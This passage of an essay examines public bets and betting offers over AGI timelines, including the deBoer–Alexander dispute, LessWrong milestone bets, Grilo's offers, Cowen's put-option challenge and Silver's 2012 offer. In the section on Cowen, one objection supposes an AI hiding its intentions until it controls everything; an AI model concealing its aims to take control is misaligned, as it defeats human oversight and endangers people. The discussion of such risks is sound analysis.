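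deBoer does have something to complain about, all the same. Alexander lent his name to a scenario with a year in its title, and most people who hear of *AI 2027* will never find the comment in which one of its writers gives it one chance in five. In June he was still describing its timeline as "slightly faster" than his median, when his median for AGI was 2034. Seven years is a long way from "slightly". His dates have also crept later, from the later 2020s or early 2030s, to the early 2030s in his reply to deBoer, to 2034 in June. None of this makes his counter-offer insincere, but a reader who took the title as a forecast had some excuse for expecting him to accept 2029.

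### Was 2036 a better bet?

Alexander's June figures fit his refusal of the 2029 date better than they fit his counter-offer. For February 2036, the same calculation gives about a 53% chance that AGI has arrived and a 50% chance that the gap is shorter than ten years, or about 27% for both. This again overstates his chances, because AGI that arrived in 2034 would have only two years to spread. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and automates more than half of jobs by the late 2030s, too late for the bet.

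Alexander may have become more cautious between February and June. In his reply to deBoer he allowed "a few years" for the economic effects, and by June his median for the gap was ten years. Or he may have expected one of the 17 conditions to fail long before AI was doing half of all knowledge work, which is plausible.

Alexander's phrase "the same bet" is also ambiguous. deBoer chose his limits for three years, and ordinary events could break some of them over ten. GDP would pass the 35% ceiling if it grew slightly more than 3% a year, which would be strong but not revolutionary growth for the United States. The S&P 500 would pass its ceiling if it rose 12.5% a year, as it might in a long bull market. Many kinds of technology can halve employment in an occupation in ten years. If Alexander meant the limits to stay the same, he was asking for a bet that was far easier for him to win, and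 deBoer had a good reason to decline it, separate from the motte-and-bailey dispute.

They could have fixed this by keeping the yearly pace and changing the totals, since growth of 35% in three years is the same pace as about 172% in ten. With such limits, the longer bet should have appealed to deBoer. He told his interviewers that AI would eliminate some jobs but would not fundamentally remake human life, and he put no end date on that claim. Kling read his scepticism as long-term and thought that many or all of his benchmarks would be breached within six or eight years. Kling would have made deBoer a modest favourite to win a bet ending in 2029, so their real disagreement is about 2036.

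Changing the odds would have been simpler. If deBoer had kept the 2029 date and risked his $5,000 against $1,000 of Alexander's, Alexander would have needed to see only about a 17% chance that some condition would fail for the bet to be worth taking. He could hardly have cited his timelines as a reason to decline. The offer would also have tested deBoer's confidence, since he called predictions of an AI revolution "very unlikely to come true" and would have needed to be about 83% sure that every condition would hold.

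Neither man seems to have proposed anything like this. The bet was still unsettled when TBPN Digest wrote about it on 18 February, and deBoer had already said he wanted to stop writing about AI for at least a year.

### Alexander's challenge to Steven Pinker

In autumn 2026 Alexander made a challenge of his own, to debate the psychologist Steven Pinker, who declined and gave his reasons. Alexander wrote that seeking truth was not his reason for proposing the debate.

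A debate has no odds and no resolution date, so Pinker's refusal can't be checked against his probabilities the way Alexander's can. Alexander also said that the purpose of his invitation wasn't to find out what is true, which makes it harder to hold the refusal against Pinker, since someone who wants to find that out has little reason to accept such an invitation.

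## Offers open to anyone who expects AGI soon

Marcus, deBoer and Alexander each challenged one person. Other people have made offers to everyone who holds a particular view. One person's silence doesn't count as an answer to such an offer, and the offer becomes a bet if even one person accepts it.

### Seven milestones on LessWrong

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, gave a more than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years. Its author wanted the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and careers, to raise the alarm. Two researchers who study AI progress thought the claim was overstated. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these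 seven things would happen:

1. AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.
2. A company trains a single model with computing worth $1 billion at rental prices, or with more than 10³⁰ operations.
3. AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
4. AI solves more than 80% of the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt.
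5. AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
6. A robot loads and unloads an ordinary dishwasher reliably, at close to human speed.
7. Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

A believer could choose between two deadlines. They could bet at even odds that at least two of the seven would happen by 1 January 2026, which made sense only if they thought the chance was above 50%. Or they could risk three dollars to win one by betting that at least two would happen by 1 January 2030, which made sense only if they thought the chance was above 75%.

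Each milestone came with its own rules. If the two sides disagreed about whether a robot met the conditions, for example, they would email the lead researcher to ask, though that researcher might well be inclined to say yes.

Two readers accepted. Tomás B. took the 2026 bet at $500 a side, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet, risking $1,500 against $500. Their bets used up the $1,000 originally offered, and at least one more reader wanted to bet but was too late.

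Another reader was later surprised that so few people had committed, when dozens or even hundreds of forum members with short timelines must have seen the offer. The reader suggested that their actual beliefs might differ from the ones they talked about. The limit partly explains the low number, since two people were enough to reach it. But someone else in the discussion had offered to copy the bet at almost any size and at better odds for the taker, so people who missed the first offer could still have bet.

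### Why other readers passed

Several readers pointed out that the odds did not contradict the post, because a person can put the chance of dangerous AI at 30% without putting the chance of reaching two milestones by 2030 at 75%. Even if dangerous AI were certain to reach two milestones by then, that person would need to see about a 64% chance of reaching them without dangerous AI to arrive at 75% overall (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.64 ≈ 0.75). Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so believers ought to think them much more likely than AGI.

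Others doubted that AI would have to reach these milestones before becoming dangerous. One wrote that an AGI might become dictator of every country and still be unable to wash dishes. The original poster, who had by then retracted the post, imagined an AI that was superb at software engineering but not much better than existing systems at modelling the physical world. Such an AI would miss the dishwasher and Tesla milestones. But the poster thought the MMLU and APPS milestones were likely and the two mathematics milestones plausible, and a believer needed only two of the seven to win.

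One critic complained that a taker would lock up money for eight years for a 33% return (about 3.7% a year), less than an index fund might earn. The terms did not require a deposit, however, so a taker could have kept the money invested in the meantime. Barnett and Besiroglu recognised that a distant payment is a weak incentive, so they also offered to split the bet into a series of two-year contracts.

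Some people declined for reasons unrelated to AI. One reader dismissed $1,000 as "basically nothing", and others answered that it was a lot of money to them. A robotics engineer agreed with the sceptics about nearly every milestone but turned down an invitation to join their side of the 3:1 bet, having no interest in betting money.

### The sceptics concede

Barnett soon regretted the bet. That summer a Google model called Minerva scored above 50% on MATH, where the earlier record he had relied on was 6.9%. He downloaded the problems, which he had previously seen only as examples in other people's posts, and found that many were simple exercises. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. Those are the break-even figures for his side, so by his own estimate he could no longer expect to profit from either bet.

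A reader then proposed a second bet with something harder in place of MATH. Barnett, who had challenged others to back their beliefs, declined, though he still thought transformative AI was decades away. He said he had been careless the first time and did not want to take the time to research a good replacement.

By March 2023 readers were arguing that Barnett had already lost. One thought that GPT-4's average score on MMLU met the first milestone, although the terms required 80% on every subject. Another cited a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer, although the terms concerned the cost of a single training run. Barnett accepted neither argument, but he did not look forward to years of people declaring victory early, so he conceded on 16 March. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December, still more than two years before the first deadline.

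Looking back, Barnett still believed in only one of the seven predictions, the one about the dishwasher. He was surprised that more people had not bet against him, but he did not conclude that AGI was close. His median date for AI that does very well on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years. His median date for AI that radically transforms the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047.

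### Vasco Grilo's offers

Vasco Grilo, a sceptic who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, has offered to bet much larger sums. In one offer, he would pay $10,000, adjusted for inflation, if a Metaculus question about superintelligent AI resolved by the end of 2028. Otherwise, the taker would pay him the same sum in January 2029.

That bet makes sense only for someone who thinks superintelligence by 2028 is more than 50% likely, and readers gave reasons why even a confident believer might decline it. Many people who expect superintelligence by then also expect it to kill them, so winning $10,000 would be of little use to them, while losing would leave them alive and owing $10,000. The bet also depended on Metaculus surviving, keeping the question's wording and resolving it in time. Grilo replied that he would accept a later date and would cancel the bet if the wording changed.

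He also sketched a bet on unemployment, which avoids the question of what counts as superintelligence. He would pay $10,000 if US unemployment averaged more than 8% in 2027 and receive $5,000 if it did not. The rate was about 4% in 2024, so it would have to roughly double for a taker to win. At those stakes, a taker would break even on average if the chance of that were one in three.

David Manheim, a superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments), bet Grilo $2,000 over the same 8% line. Manheim's timelines had shortened, but he was also pessimistic about American economic policy. He thought the terms were close to fair and mostly wanted his views on record. One reader wished he had held out for better odds, because a bet is more informative when both sides expect a clear profit.

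One of Grilo's bets was with Greg Colbourn, who wants AI development paused. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* announced a bet on whether AI would kill everyone by the end of 2027. Grilo, the sceptic, would pay in advance, which is one way to deal with money losing its value after AGI. Colbourn would have preferred a deadline five years away but accepted this one so that the first bet of its kind could happen. Another reader who was worried about AI offered to bet on Grilo's side, since people can fear AI without expecting it to kill everyone by then.

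Takers used up Barnett and Besiroglu's offers, but Grilo kept inviting bets of up to $10,000 after people had accepted some of his. One potential taker may have found even that sum too small to be worth the trouble.

### The AI Futures Project invites its critics

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, which also carries Alexander's name, and then asked sceptics to propose bets against it. In a post about reactions to the scenario, the team reported many offers and two confirmed bets.

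Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the "superhuman coder" milestone in *AI 2027* by the end of 2028. Guillermo Rauch, the Vercel chief executive whose exchange with Musk produced the forecast for 2027, will judge the bet. Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than an older forecast by Kokotajlo, *What 2026 Looks Like*. The *AI 2027* team receives $800 if Kulveit is wrong and pays him $100 if he is right. The team needs only about an 11% chance of winning to break even (100 / 900), yet the post's writer thought they were "basically giving money away to Jan". The possible judges for this bet include three people and the top three AI models at the time.

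The team therefore had $200 at risk on a scenario whose website almost a million people had visited. It was still working through the other offers and did not want many more of the same kind. Most of the offers were about whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, would happen in 2027 or 2028. The team wrote that betting on this repeatedly would get boring. It preferred conditional bets about what would follow if the explosion happened.

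Boredom is a weak reason to decline a bet for someone who expects to win, since each extra bet at good odds adds to their expected profit. But ten bets on the same event all win or lose together, so they multiply the possible loss without giving the public any new information.

The team had a better reason to be choosy about dates. It said that its median date for AGI was later than its single most likely date because shocks could cause delays. In its example, a market crash, a war over Taiwan and widespread public unrest each have a 30% chance. Each probably won't happen, but if they are independent, there is about a 66% chance of at least one (1 − 0.7³). The team can therefore expect even its most likely story to run late, and if so, the team should turn down an even-odds bet on that story's dates.

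| Offer | Who proposed it | The believer wins if | Chance the believer needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu, first deadline | Sceptics | Two of seven milestones by January 2026 | 50% | One taker; sceptics conceded |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, second deadline | Sceptics | Two of seven milestones by January 2030 | 75% | One taker; sceptics conceded |
| Grilo on superintelligence | Sceptic | Metaculus question resolves by the end of 2028 | 50% | Readers objected to the terms |
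| Grilo on unemployment | Sceptic | US rate averages above 8% in 2027 | 33% | A $2,000 bet over the same 8% line |
| AI Futures Project and Basch | Sceptic, at the believers' invitation | Superhuman coder by the end of 2028 | 50% | Accepted |
| AI Futures Project and Kulveit | Sceptic, at the believers' invitation | New scenario proves more accurate than the old one | 11% | Accepted |

### Tyler Cowen's challenge to trade

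Since 2023 Cowen has been asking people who expect an AI catastrophe why they do not short the market (place trades that profit when share prices fall). Climateer Invest's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reprints a November 2024 essay replying to him.

The challenge has an advantage over Marcus's offers to Musk. Anyone with savings and a brokerage account can bet against the stock market on any working day, for almost any sum, without needing an opponent to reply or a judge to agree on. A clearing house guarantees payment on exchange-traded options. So a person who predicts disaster but does not trade looks like someone who has declined a bet.

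In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen suggests that worriers spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on far "out of the money" put options and keep the rest of their portfolio in shares. A put gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price, and it is far out of the money when that price is well below the current one. Such a put costs little and pays only if the market collapses, and the buyer can never lose more than the purchase price.

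He also answers most of the usual excuses. If markets are bad at pricing rare, distant dangers, as some people say, then puts are too cheap and worriers should buy more of them. People who don't know which companies to short can buy puts on the whole market, because a danger to the whole economy should pull it down. Buyers don't need to know the date or find a ten-year option, since they can buy new puts as the old ones expire.

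A harder objection is that an AI would hide its intentions until it controlled everything, so the market would never fall in time. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen replies that anyone making this objection is already worried. If the evidence so far has persuaded them, cyberattacks and other incidents should eventually persuade other investors, and the puts would gain value long before any catastrophe. If the catastrophe comes without warning, the buyer has lost only savings they would never have spent.

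Cowen does not count shares in AI companies as an answer. Investors who are wrong about AI can still earn a normal return on their shares, whereas put buyers who are wrong lose their money. When worriers refuse to buy puts, he suspects they sense "deep down" that AI will not be so bad.

### What the worriers answer

Cowen was responding to Tom Chivers, a journalist who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a real chance that it will kill everyone. Chivers would lose money by shorting the market if the economy boomed, and he would have no use for his winnings if AI killed everyone.

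Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that people worried about AI safety mostly give him bullish investment advice. They told him to buy Nvidia, and some recommend out-of-the-money calls on index funds, which pay if the market rises sharply. They think AI will transform the economy and might then destroy humanity, and the first belief matters more to an investor. For a trader, the opposite view is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias finds it a little embarrassing that the worriers are so hard to tell apart from the optimists.

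Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* also lists "We bought Nvidia" among the common answers to Cowen. Buying the shares is good evidence that the worriers believe in powerful AI, but it doesn't show that they expect a catastrophe, because an optimist would have bought the same shares.

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and puts the chance of doom at 50%, expects an "Icarus curve", in which AI is the best thing that has ever happened to the economy until it stops obeying people (Shapira, 2026, *I Raised an AI Investor's P(Doom) Live On Air*). An investor who shorted the market while it was rising would lose money for years.

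He has also argued that a worrier can think shares are fairly priced. In an October 2026 discussion of Cowen's question with the journalist Robert Wright, Shapira cited a "doomer" valuation that puts the S&P 500 at 20 times its expected profits, about where it already trades. A simple version of such a calculation shows how this is possible. If profits grow at a yearly rate *g*, investors require a return *r*, and each year brings a chance *h* that everything ends, then shares are worth roughly

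1 / (*r* − *g* + *h*)

times current profits. With a required return of 8%, growth of 3% and no chance of doom, that comes to 20. With a 5% yearly chance of doom and growth of 8%, it is also 20. These are made-up figures, but they show that a large fear and a large hope can cancel out in the price of a share.

Cowen's combination of shares and puts partly addresses this, because its owner still gains while the market rises. But the puts are useful only if the market crashes while people are still alive and exchanges are still paying. Cowen thinks many or most bad scenarios include such a stage. Someone who expects a sudden disaster could consider doom very likely and still have little use for puts.

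How long the buyer has to wait matters too. Let *h* again be the yearly chance of catastrophe, let *w* be the share of catastrophes that begin with a crash in which the puts pay, and let *M* be the payout as a multiple of what a year's puts cost. Leaving aside ordinary recessions, the puts make money on average when

*hwM* > 1.

Shapira's 50% chance of doom by 2050 is about 2.8% a year. To break even, he would need puts that pay about 35 times their cost if every catastrophe came with a warning crash, and about 70 times if only half did. With a warning crash every time, someone who sees a 10% chance over 20 years would need a multiple of about 190, and someone who sees a 50% chance within ten years would need about 15. Cowen's challenge is therefore fair to people who expect catastrophe soon and think it will come with warnings. It is much weaker against people who expect a small risk over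 a long period, because they would probably spend thousands of dollars a year and get nothing back.

People with little money to spare have even less reason to accept. *A bet for Samo Burja* was written by someone who could not afford a large stake because leaving a well-paid job for safety research was already "a bet against the universe". That move was an expensive risk taken on a belief about AI, but it would not appear in a brokerage account.

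Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* describes some narrower trades. Fear of AI-assisted hacking has helped shares in cyber-security companies such as CrowdStrike, whose price more than doubled in six months. Someone worried about such attacks could also buy credit-default swaps on the debt of regional banks that hackers might target, which pay out if the banks default. Insurance would be the natural way to cover larger disasters, but several big insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks. Neither buyers nor sellers know how to price these risks, because there is so little evidence.

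### The same argument with interest rates

Much of this dispute is about which way share prices would move. *AGI and the EMH*, published by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish in January 2023, avoided that problem by looking at real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what investors know.) Chow and colleagues explain that real rates affect the price of every asset, because the value of future income depends on the rate at which investors discount it.

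Their argument starts from people's reasons to save. If AI is likely to kill everyone soon, there is little point in putting money aside. If AI is about to make everyone rich, there is also little point, since people would rather spend while they are still comparatively poor. In both cases, Chow and colleagues argue, people save less, so borrowers have to pay more to attract money and real rates rise. The standard model of saving gives approximately

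*r* = *ρ* + *m* + *γg*

where *r* is the real rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *m* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *γ* is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With *ρ* at 1%, *γ* at 1, growth of 2% and no danger of extinction, the real rate is 3%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction raises it to 8%. Growth of 10% without any such danger raises it to 11%.

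Chow and colleagues found in historical data that real interest rates had moved with future growth. They then put AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's probabilities for AI timelines into their model, which produced much higher rates than the actual ones. Real rates for loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and the researchers concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years.

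Market prices implied that short timelines were wrong. Anyone who disagreed could short long-term bonds, whose prices fall when rates rise, and this trade did not depend on whether AI would turn out well. A 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end would lose about 58% of its value if its rate rose from 2% to 5%. Anyone can also test the argument by checking whether long-term real rates rise before AGI arrives, as they should if investors come to expect it soon.

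This is a better challenge than the one about shares, because Chivers and Yglesias cannot answer it by saying that AI will be good for business. Shapira seems to find it strong, since he and Wright titled one chapter of their discussion "Interest Rates: Where Cowen Has Me".

But a bond trade also has to pay off while money is still useful. An investor who waits for AGI itself will end up either dead or so rich that the profit hardly matters. To profit sooner, believers need other investors to change their minds. The sensible response to short timelines may therefore be to spend more now, but no one person can spend enough to move world interest rates. A small group of believers could be right about AGI and have no visible effect on bond prices. Low rates in early 2023 were good evidence of what most investors expected, but much weaker evidence of whether a particular forecaster was sincere.

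### Terms that people can change

Readers could argue with the forum offers, and some of the arguments led to bets. Helm-Burger asked for an arbiter, and Colbourn agreed to an earlier date than he wanted. In 2023 another reader was willing to take the 2030 side against Barnett and Besiroglu if they would cancel the bet should the major laboratories deliberately slow down. Someone asked whether OpenAI's months of testing GPT-4 before its release would count, which revealed a gap in the proposed condition while it could still be fixed.

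The economist Bryan Caplan spent about a month negotiating a bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Caplan gives the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, real world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky agreed to let Caplan judge the result. He expects AI to change the economy dramatically but does not know whether for better or worse, and these terms let him bet on both. The bet favors him if the chance of either extreme is above about 17%.

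Cowen's challenge has no terms that anyone could accept or amend. He suggests a yearly sum, but he has not said how long a worrier must pay it, how far the market must fall to prove the worrier right, or what would make him admit he was wrong. Chivers refused and gave his reasons. Yglesias's acquaintances who buy calls have in effect made a counter-offer, but Cowen does not accept long positions as evidence. Nobody can tell how many others have ignored him, because brokerage accounts are private. Cowen writes that "few (if any)" worriers hold such puts, but he gives no figures.

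He could turn the challenge into an offer by naming a fall in share prices, a deadline and odds. Two people have already made such a bet. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* sets stakes of $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. The man betting on the crash, who posts as Remmelt, treats it as a hedge and would give his winnings to someone organising resistance to weakened AI companies. His opponent is an experienced trader who expects to make a profit. Remmelt expects a crash because he thinks AI companies are spending too much on data centres for products that are becoming commodities. That is close to the bubble theory that Yglesias calls the opposite of the worriers' view, and it gives Remmelt a much simpler reason to bet on falling prices than Chivers or Shapira has.

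## What an unaccepted offer does for the person who makes it

Musk never answered Marcus's offers to bet, but Marcus could still cite them against him. In September 2026, when Marcus wanted his readers to distrust Musk's latest forecast, he mentioned in passing that he had twice offered to bet a million dollars and had heard nothing. Wadhwa used the 2022 offer the same way. In an article for the magazine of Duke CE, a business education company, he noted that Musk had not accepted and asked, "What's stopping him?" Because Musk didn't accept, Marcus and Wadhwa can keep citing the offer for years without the risk of losing a bet.

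Offering a bet lets a challenger define the dispute, even before the other side fails to answer. Musk's 2022 post did not define AGI, and Alexander joked in Astral Codex Ten that every discussion of AGI traditionally has to invent a new definition. Marcus supplied one by writing five tests, and forecasters then argued much more about those tests than about what Musk had meant. Musk could have ignored an ordinary rebuttal without anybody noticing, but once Marcus had named a sum and asked "Deal?", readers expected an answer.

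Offers also attract readers. Wadhwa and Marcus wrote that Marcus's newsletter had nearly 10,000 views within a couple of hours of Wadhwa matching the stake. deBoer, who called himself a "widely-ignored prophet" on AI, openly treated his offer to Alexander as a way to be heard.

Someone who offers to bet a million dollars sounds surer than someone who writes "I doubt it". How much surer readers can infer he is depends on what he stands to lose by making the offer.

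### What a million-dollar offer costs

Most challengers can expect a refusal. Asked on Twitter in 2013 why people who favour betting don't bet more, Caplan answered that getting people who are wrong to bet is "like pulling teeth" (Econlib, 2013). Marcus also expected Musk to refuse his April 2024 offer. Days after making it, he reported that a prediction market gave Musk about a 7% chance of accepting, and he agreed with that estimate.

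Marcus also called Musk's claim "almost certain to be untrue". He gave no figure, so suppose for illustration that he had a 1% chance of losing. His expected loss, before counting anything he might win, was

0.07 × 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $700.

If the possible winnings count as well, the offer was worth money to him:

0.07 × (0.99 − 0.01) × $1,000,000 = $68,600.

The $700 estimate holds only if Musk was no more likely to accept when he was going to win. That is doubtful, because Musk runs an AI company and might have accepted after seeing a result that Marcus didn't know about. But Marcus could lose only if AI met the terms, which had a 1% chance. Even if Musk were certain to accept in that case, Marcus's expected loss would be $10,000. The headline sum is therefore at least a hundred times his expected loss.

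deBoer may have risked more with a two-hundredth of the money. In February 2026 Manifold traders gave him a 61% chance of winning on his original terms, so if Alexander had accepted, deBoer's expected loss before winnings would have been 39% of $5,000, or $1,950. That is more than $700 as long as Alexander had at least a 36% chance of accepting. Alexander writes about prediction markets and did reply, so deBoer had much more reason than Marcus to think that he might have to pay.

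An offer with no closing date can also become more expensive for the person who made it. Musk can still accept Marcus's 2022 offer, so he can watch AI improve and take the bet only if he likes his chances, which are already better than they were in 2022. Marcus could withdraw the offer, though, since nothing binds him to keep it open.

A person who offers a bet also risks their reputation. Marcus said publicly that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2025, and if he had been wrong, people would have quoted it back to him whether or not Musk had accepted. For a professional critic, that would probably be worse than losing $700. But he would have run the same risk by publishing a dated prediction with no money attached.

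### When onlookers raise the stake

Hankejh multiplied the 2024 stake by ten within moments. On the same assumptions, his expected loss was $7,000, provided he would have paid. He had not deposited anything, so he would have lost money only if Musk had accepted, AI had met the terms and Hankejh had paid.

A reader of Marcus saw how easy it was to make such an offer and offered to put in $50 million, adding "Not my money tho". Anyone can name a larger sum when nobody has to show the money, so an observer learns almost nothing from the size of the offer.

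The backers of the 2022 offer had a further advantage, because they joined when Musk had still not replied, and each hour of silence made it less likely that they would ever have to pay. Several experts taking the same side is some evidence about AI, but a signed letter would have provided the same evidence. If each of them had paid $100,000 into an account that Musk could claim on agreed terms, the deposits would have shown that the sceptics had the money and were willing to lose it.

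### Nate Silver's offer to Joe Scarborough

The best-known argument about whether such offers are useful concerns the 2012 US presidential election. That autumn Nate Silver, who wrote the forecasting blog FiveThirtyEight for The New York Times, gave President Obama a 73.6% chance of re-election. Joe Scarborough, an MSNBC television host, thought the race was 50-50 and called Silver a partisan "joke", according to The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet*.

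On 1 November, five days before the vote, Silver offered to bet Scarborough $1,000 on an Obama win, with the money going to the Red Cross. HuffPost (2012) reports that Scarborough proposed that they both donate whatever the result, and that Silver then doubled the stake. Later that day Scarborough agreed to give the Red Cross $1,000 after a reader offered to match it, and Silver did not respond. Obama won the election. Scarborough's counterproposal in effect left out the forecast, so he came away looking generous without having risked anything on his view of the race.

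Silver told Margaret Sullivan, the public editor who handled complaints about the Times, that the offer was "half playful and half serious". He said Scarborough had been calling him an idiot and a partisan, and he wanted Scarborough to "put some integrity behind it". Sullivan agreed with Silver that a close popular vote doesn't make the result a coin toss. But she called the offer a bad idea and inappropriate for someone readers saw as a Times journalist, because it would help critics portray him as a partisan trying to sway the outcome.

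Other journalists disagreed about how much this mattered. Rieder's *Score This One for Nate Silver* (2012), in the American Journalism Review, called Sullivan "way off base". CJR's *Audit Notes* (2012) said she was probably right on the narrow point but called the affair a tempest in a teapot. It welcomed the attention the row had drawn to what Silver actually does. By that measure, the offer succeeded even though nobody accepted it.

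Sullivan's objection is about newspapers and hardly applies to Marcus or deBoer, who write their own newsletters. Silver's odds are a bigger problem. By the time The Week wrote about the offer, his model gave Obama an 80.9% chance of winning, so an even-odds bet of $1,000 was worth about $618 to Silver on average (0.809 × $1,000 − 0.191 × $1,000). If Scarborough sincerely thought the race was 50-50, the bet was worth nothing to him on average, so he had no financial reason to accept it.

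Silver could have fixed this by risking $2,000 against $1,000. Someone who believed the race was 50-50 would then expect to gain $500, and Silver would still expect to gain about $427. Scarborough would have had to explain why he turned down that offer if he had done so.

### "A bet is a tax on bullshit"

Alex Tabarrok, an economist who writes Marginal Revolution with Cowen, defended Silver there in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). He thought Sullivan had treated betting as unseemly without arguing against it. The closest thing to an argument he could find was that a bet gives Silver an interest in who wins.

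Tabarrok answered that Silver didn't have to back Obama. If the model was right, Silver should have been willing to take either side at the odds it implied, which Tabarrok put between three and four to one. A coin toss could decide which side he got. The Times could even hold back part of Silver's salary, bet it at those odds on a randomly chosen side, and not tell him which side until after the election. Silver would then have a reason to want his probabilities to be accurate without having one to favor either candidate.

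His general argument is that a bet costs a bullshitter more than it costs an honest person, so "the willingness to bet signals honest belief". Suppose two people each offer to bet $1 million at even odds. One believes the chance of winning is 99%, and the other privately believes it is 30%. If somebody accepts, the honest one expects to gain $980,000 and the bluffer expects to lose $400,000. A bluffer would therefore not make the offer, so an observer could learn something from a person's willingness to bet.

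This works much less well when nobody is likely to accept. Write *a* for the chance of acceptance, *S* for the stake and *p* for the chance of winning. At even odds the offer is worth

*aS*(2*p* − 1)

on average. With *a* at 7%, the bluffer's expected loss shrinks from $400,000 to $28,000, and anyone who valued the publicity at more than that would make the offer anyway. Tabarrok's tax falls on bets, and a challenger who picks an opponent sure to ignore him pays almost none of it.

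Still, some of the benefits don't depend on anyone accepting the offer. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, Tabarrok added that betting, as a tax on bullshit, also reduces the supply of it, because people who may have to bet think more carefully. He conceded that one bettor had arranged his bets so that he couldn't lose, so they revealed nothing about his beliefs. But he thought this was unusual, since most personal bets have terms that nobody can trade elsewhere. That is also true of the AGI offers, whose terms are very unusual.

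Someone who wants to offer a bet has to write down what would prove them wrong. The World Economic Forum's *This is how to settle public debates* (2016) gives "unemployment will remain high for years" as an example of a phrase that sounds good on television but can't be tested. A bettor has to replace "high" with a percentage and "years" with a date.

Other people can use the terms of an offer even if the person challenged never replies. Marcus and Brundage took much of the text of their bet from Marcus's unanswered offers. On LessWrong, zeshen copied deBoer's conditions and used them to record a personal forecast, item by item. Without that list, observers would have had only a general attitude to agree or disagree with.

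In *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option*, on Bet On It, Caplan argues that bets clarify what people are claiming and raise the cost of being wrong. An unaccepted offer can clarify a claim nearly as well as a bet, but it adds little to the cost of being wrong. Caplan reports that Cowen gives bets no value as evidence, which is odd because Cowen keeps asking people who worry about AI to buy put options.

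### The advantages of the challenger

The person who makes an offer usually writes the terms, and an offer on favorable terms doesn't take much courage to make. One of Marcus's readers complained that the 2022 tests seemed designed so that he could well win even if AGI existed by 2029. A more sympathetic reader hoped Musk would accept because the bet would be "free money" for Marcus.

The challenger also chooses when to make the offer. Marcus made his 2024 offer the day after Musk's interview, when people were still talking about it, and Silver made his in the last week of a campaign. This isn't dishonest, but it means the challenger has had time to think about the terms, while the other person has to respond in front of a waiting audience.

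A much richer opponent has little reason to respond. Wadhwa and Marcus themselves called $500,000 "chump change" for Musk. Financial Express' *'I'm actually going to'* (2026) put his fortune at around $700 billion in July 2026, so winning $1 million would mean as much to him as 14 cents to someone with $100,000. If he replied, his critic would get more attention, and a headline if Musk lost. An offer therefore benefits the challenger more when the opponent is much more famous.

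A challenge that same month from the economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu suggests that a reply may depend on what the person challenged gains by replying. Musk had said that AI would make money irrelevant by 2036. Acemoglu suggested that he pledge to give away his wealth, which Acemoglu put at about $1 trillion, by that year to charities approved by an impartial body. Acemoglu staked nothing, so his expected loss was zero, but Musk replied, "I am actually going to do something along these lines!" Mint's *After Elon Musk's 'money won't matter in 2036' remark* notes that he gave no details, so he had not accepted the challenge. But he could look generous by answering Acemoglu, whereas Marcus had offered him only the chance to win money he didn't need.

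Critics also see a wager as a substitute for an argument. On Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, readers debated his view that people should bet for the same reason they argue, to persuade others. One commenter imagined two engineers who each propose a circuit. One bets that his works, and the other writes an analysis showing why hers should. The commenter said the bet could be "buying persuasiveness with money", and that even a sincere bet shows only that the engineer believes in the circuit. The commenter added that a designer known for rarely making mistakes wouldn't need to bet.

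By that standard, Marcus's 2022 letter does well, since he gave four reasons for doubting Musk before he mentioned $100,000. His April 2024 letter is closer to a stunt. In it, Marcus quotes Musk, says he doesn't believe the prediction, and asks whether Musk will take a $10 million bet. Marcus gave his reasons a few days later, when Musk had still not replied.

Pressing people to bet can also turn unpleasant. The science writer Razib Khan, who defended Silver in Discover, admitted that he had come close to harassing commenters who doubted the polls but wouldn't bet.

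### What would make an offer more informative

Putting the money in escrow, where a third party holds it, would raise the cost of making an offer the most. If Marcus could have earned 4% a year on his $1 million, locking it up from April 2024 to the end of 2025 would have cost him about $70,000, whether or not Musk replied. That is a hundred times the expected loss worked out above. A shorter lock-up, such as thirty days at a cost of about $3,300, would be enough to show that the money exists.

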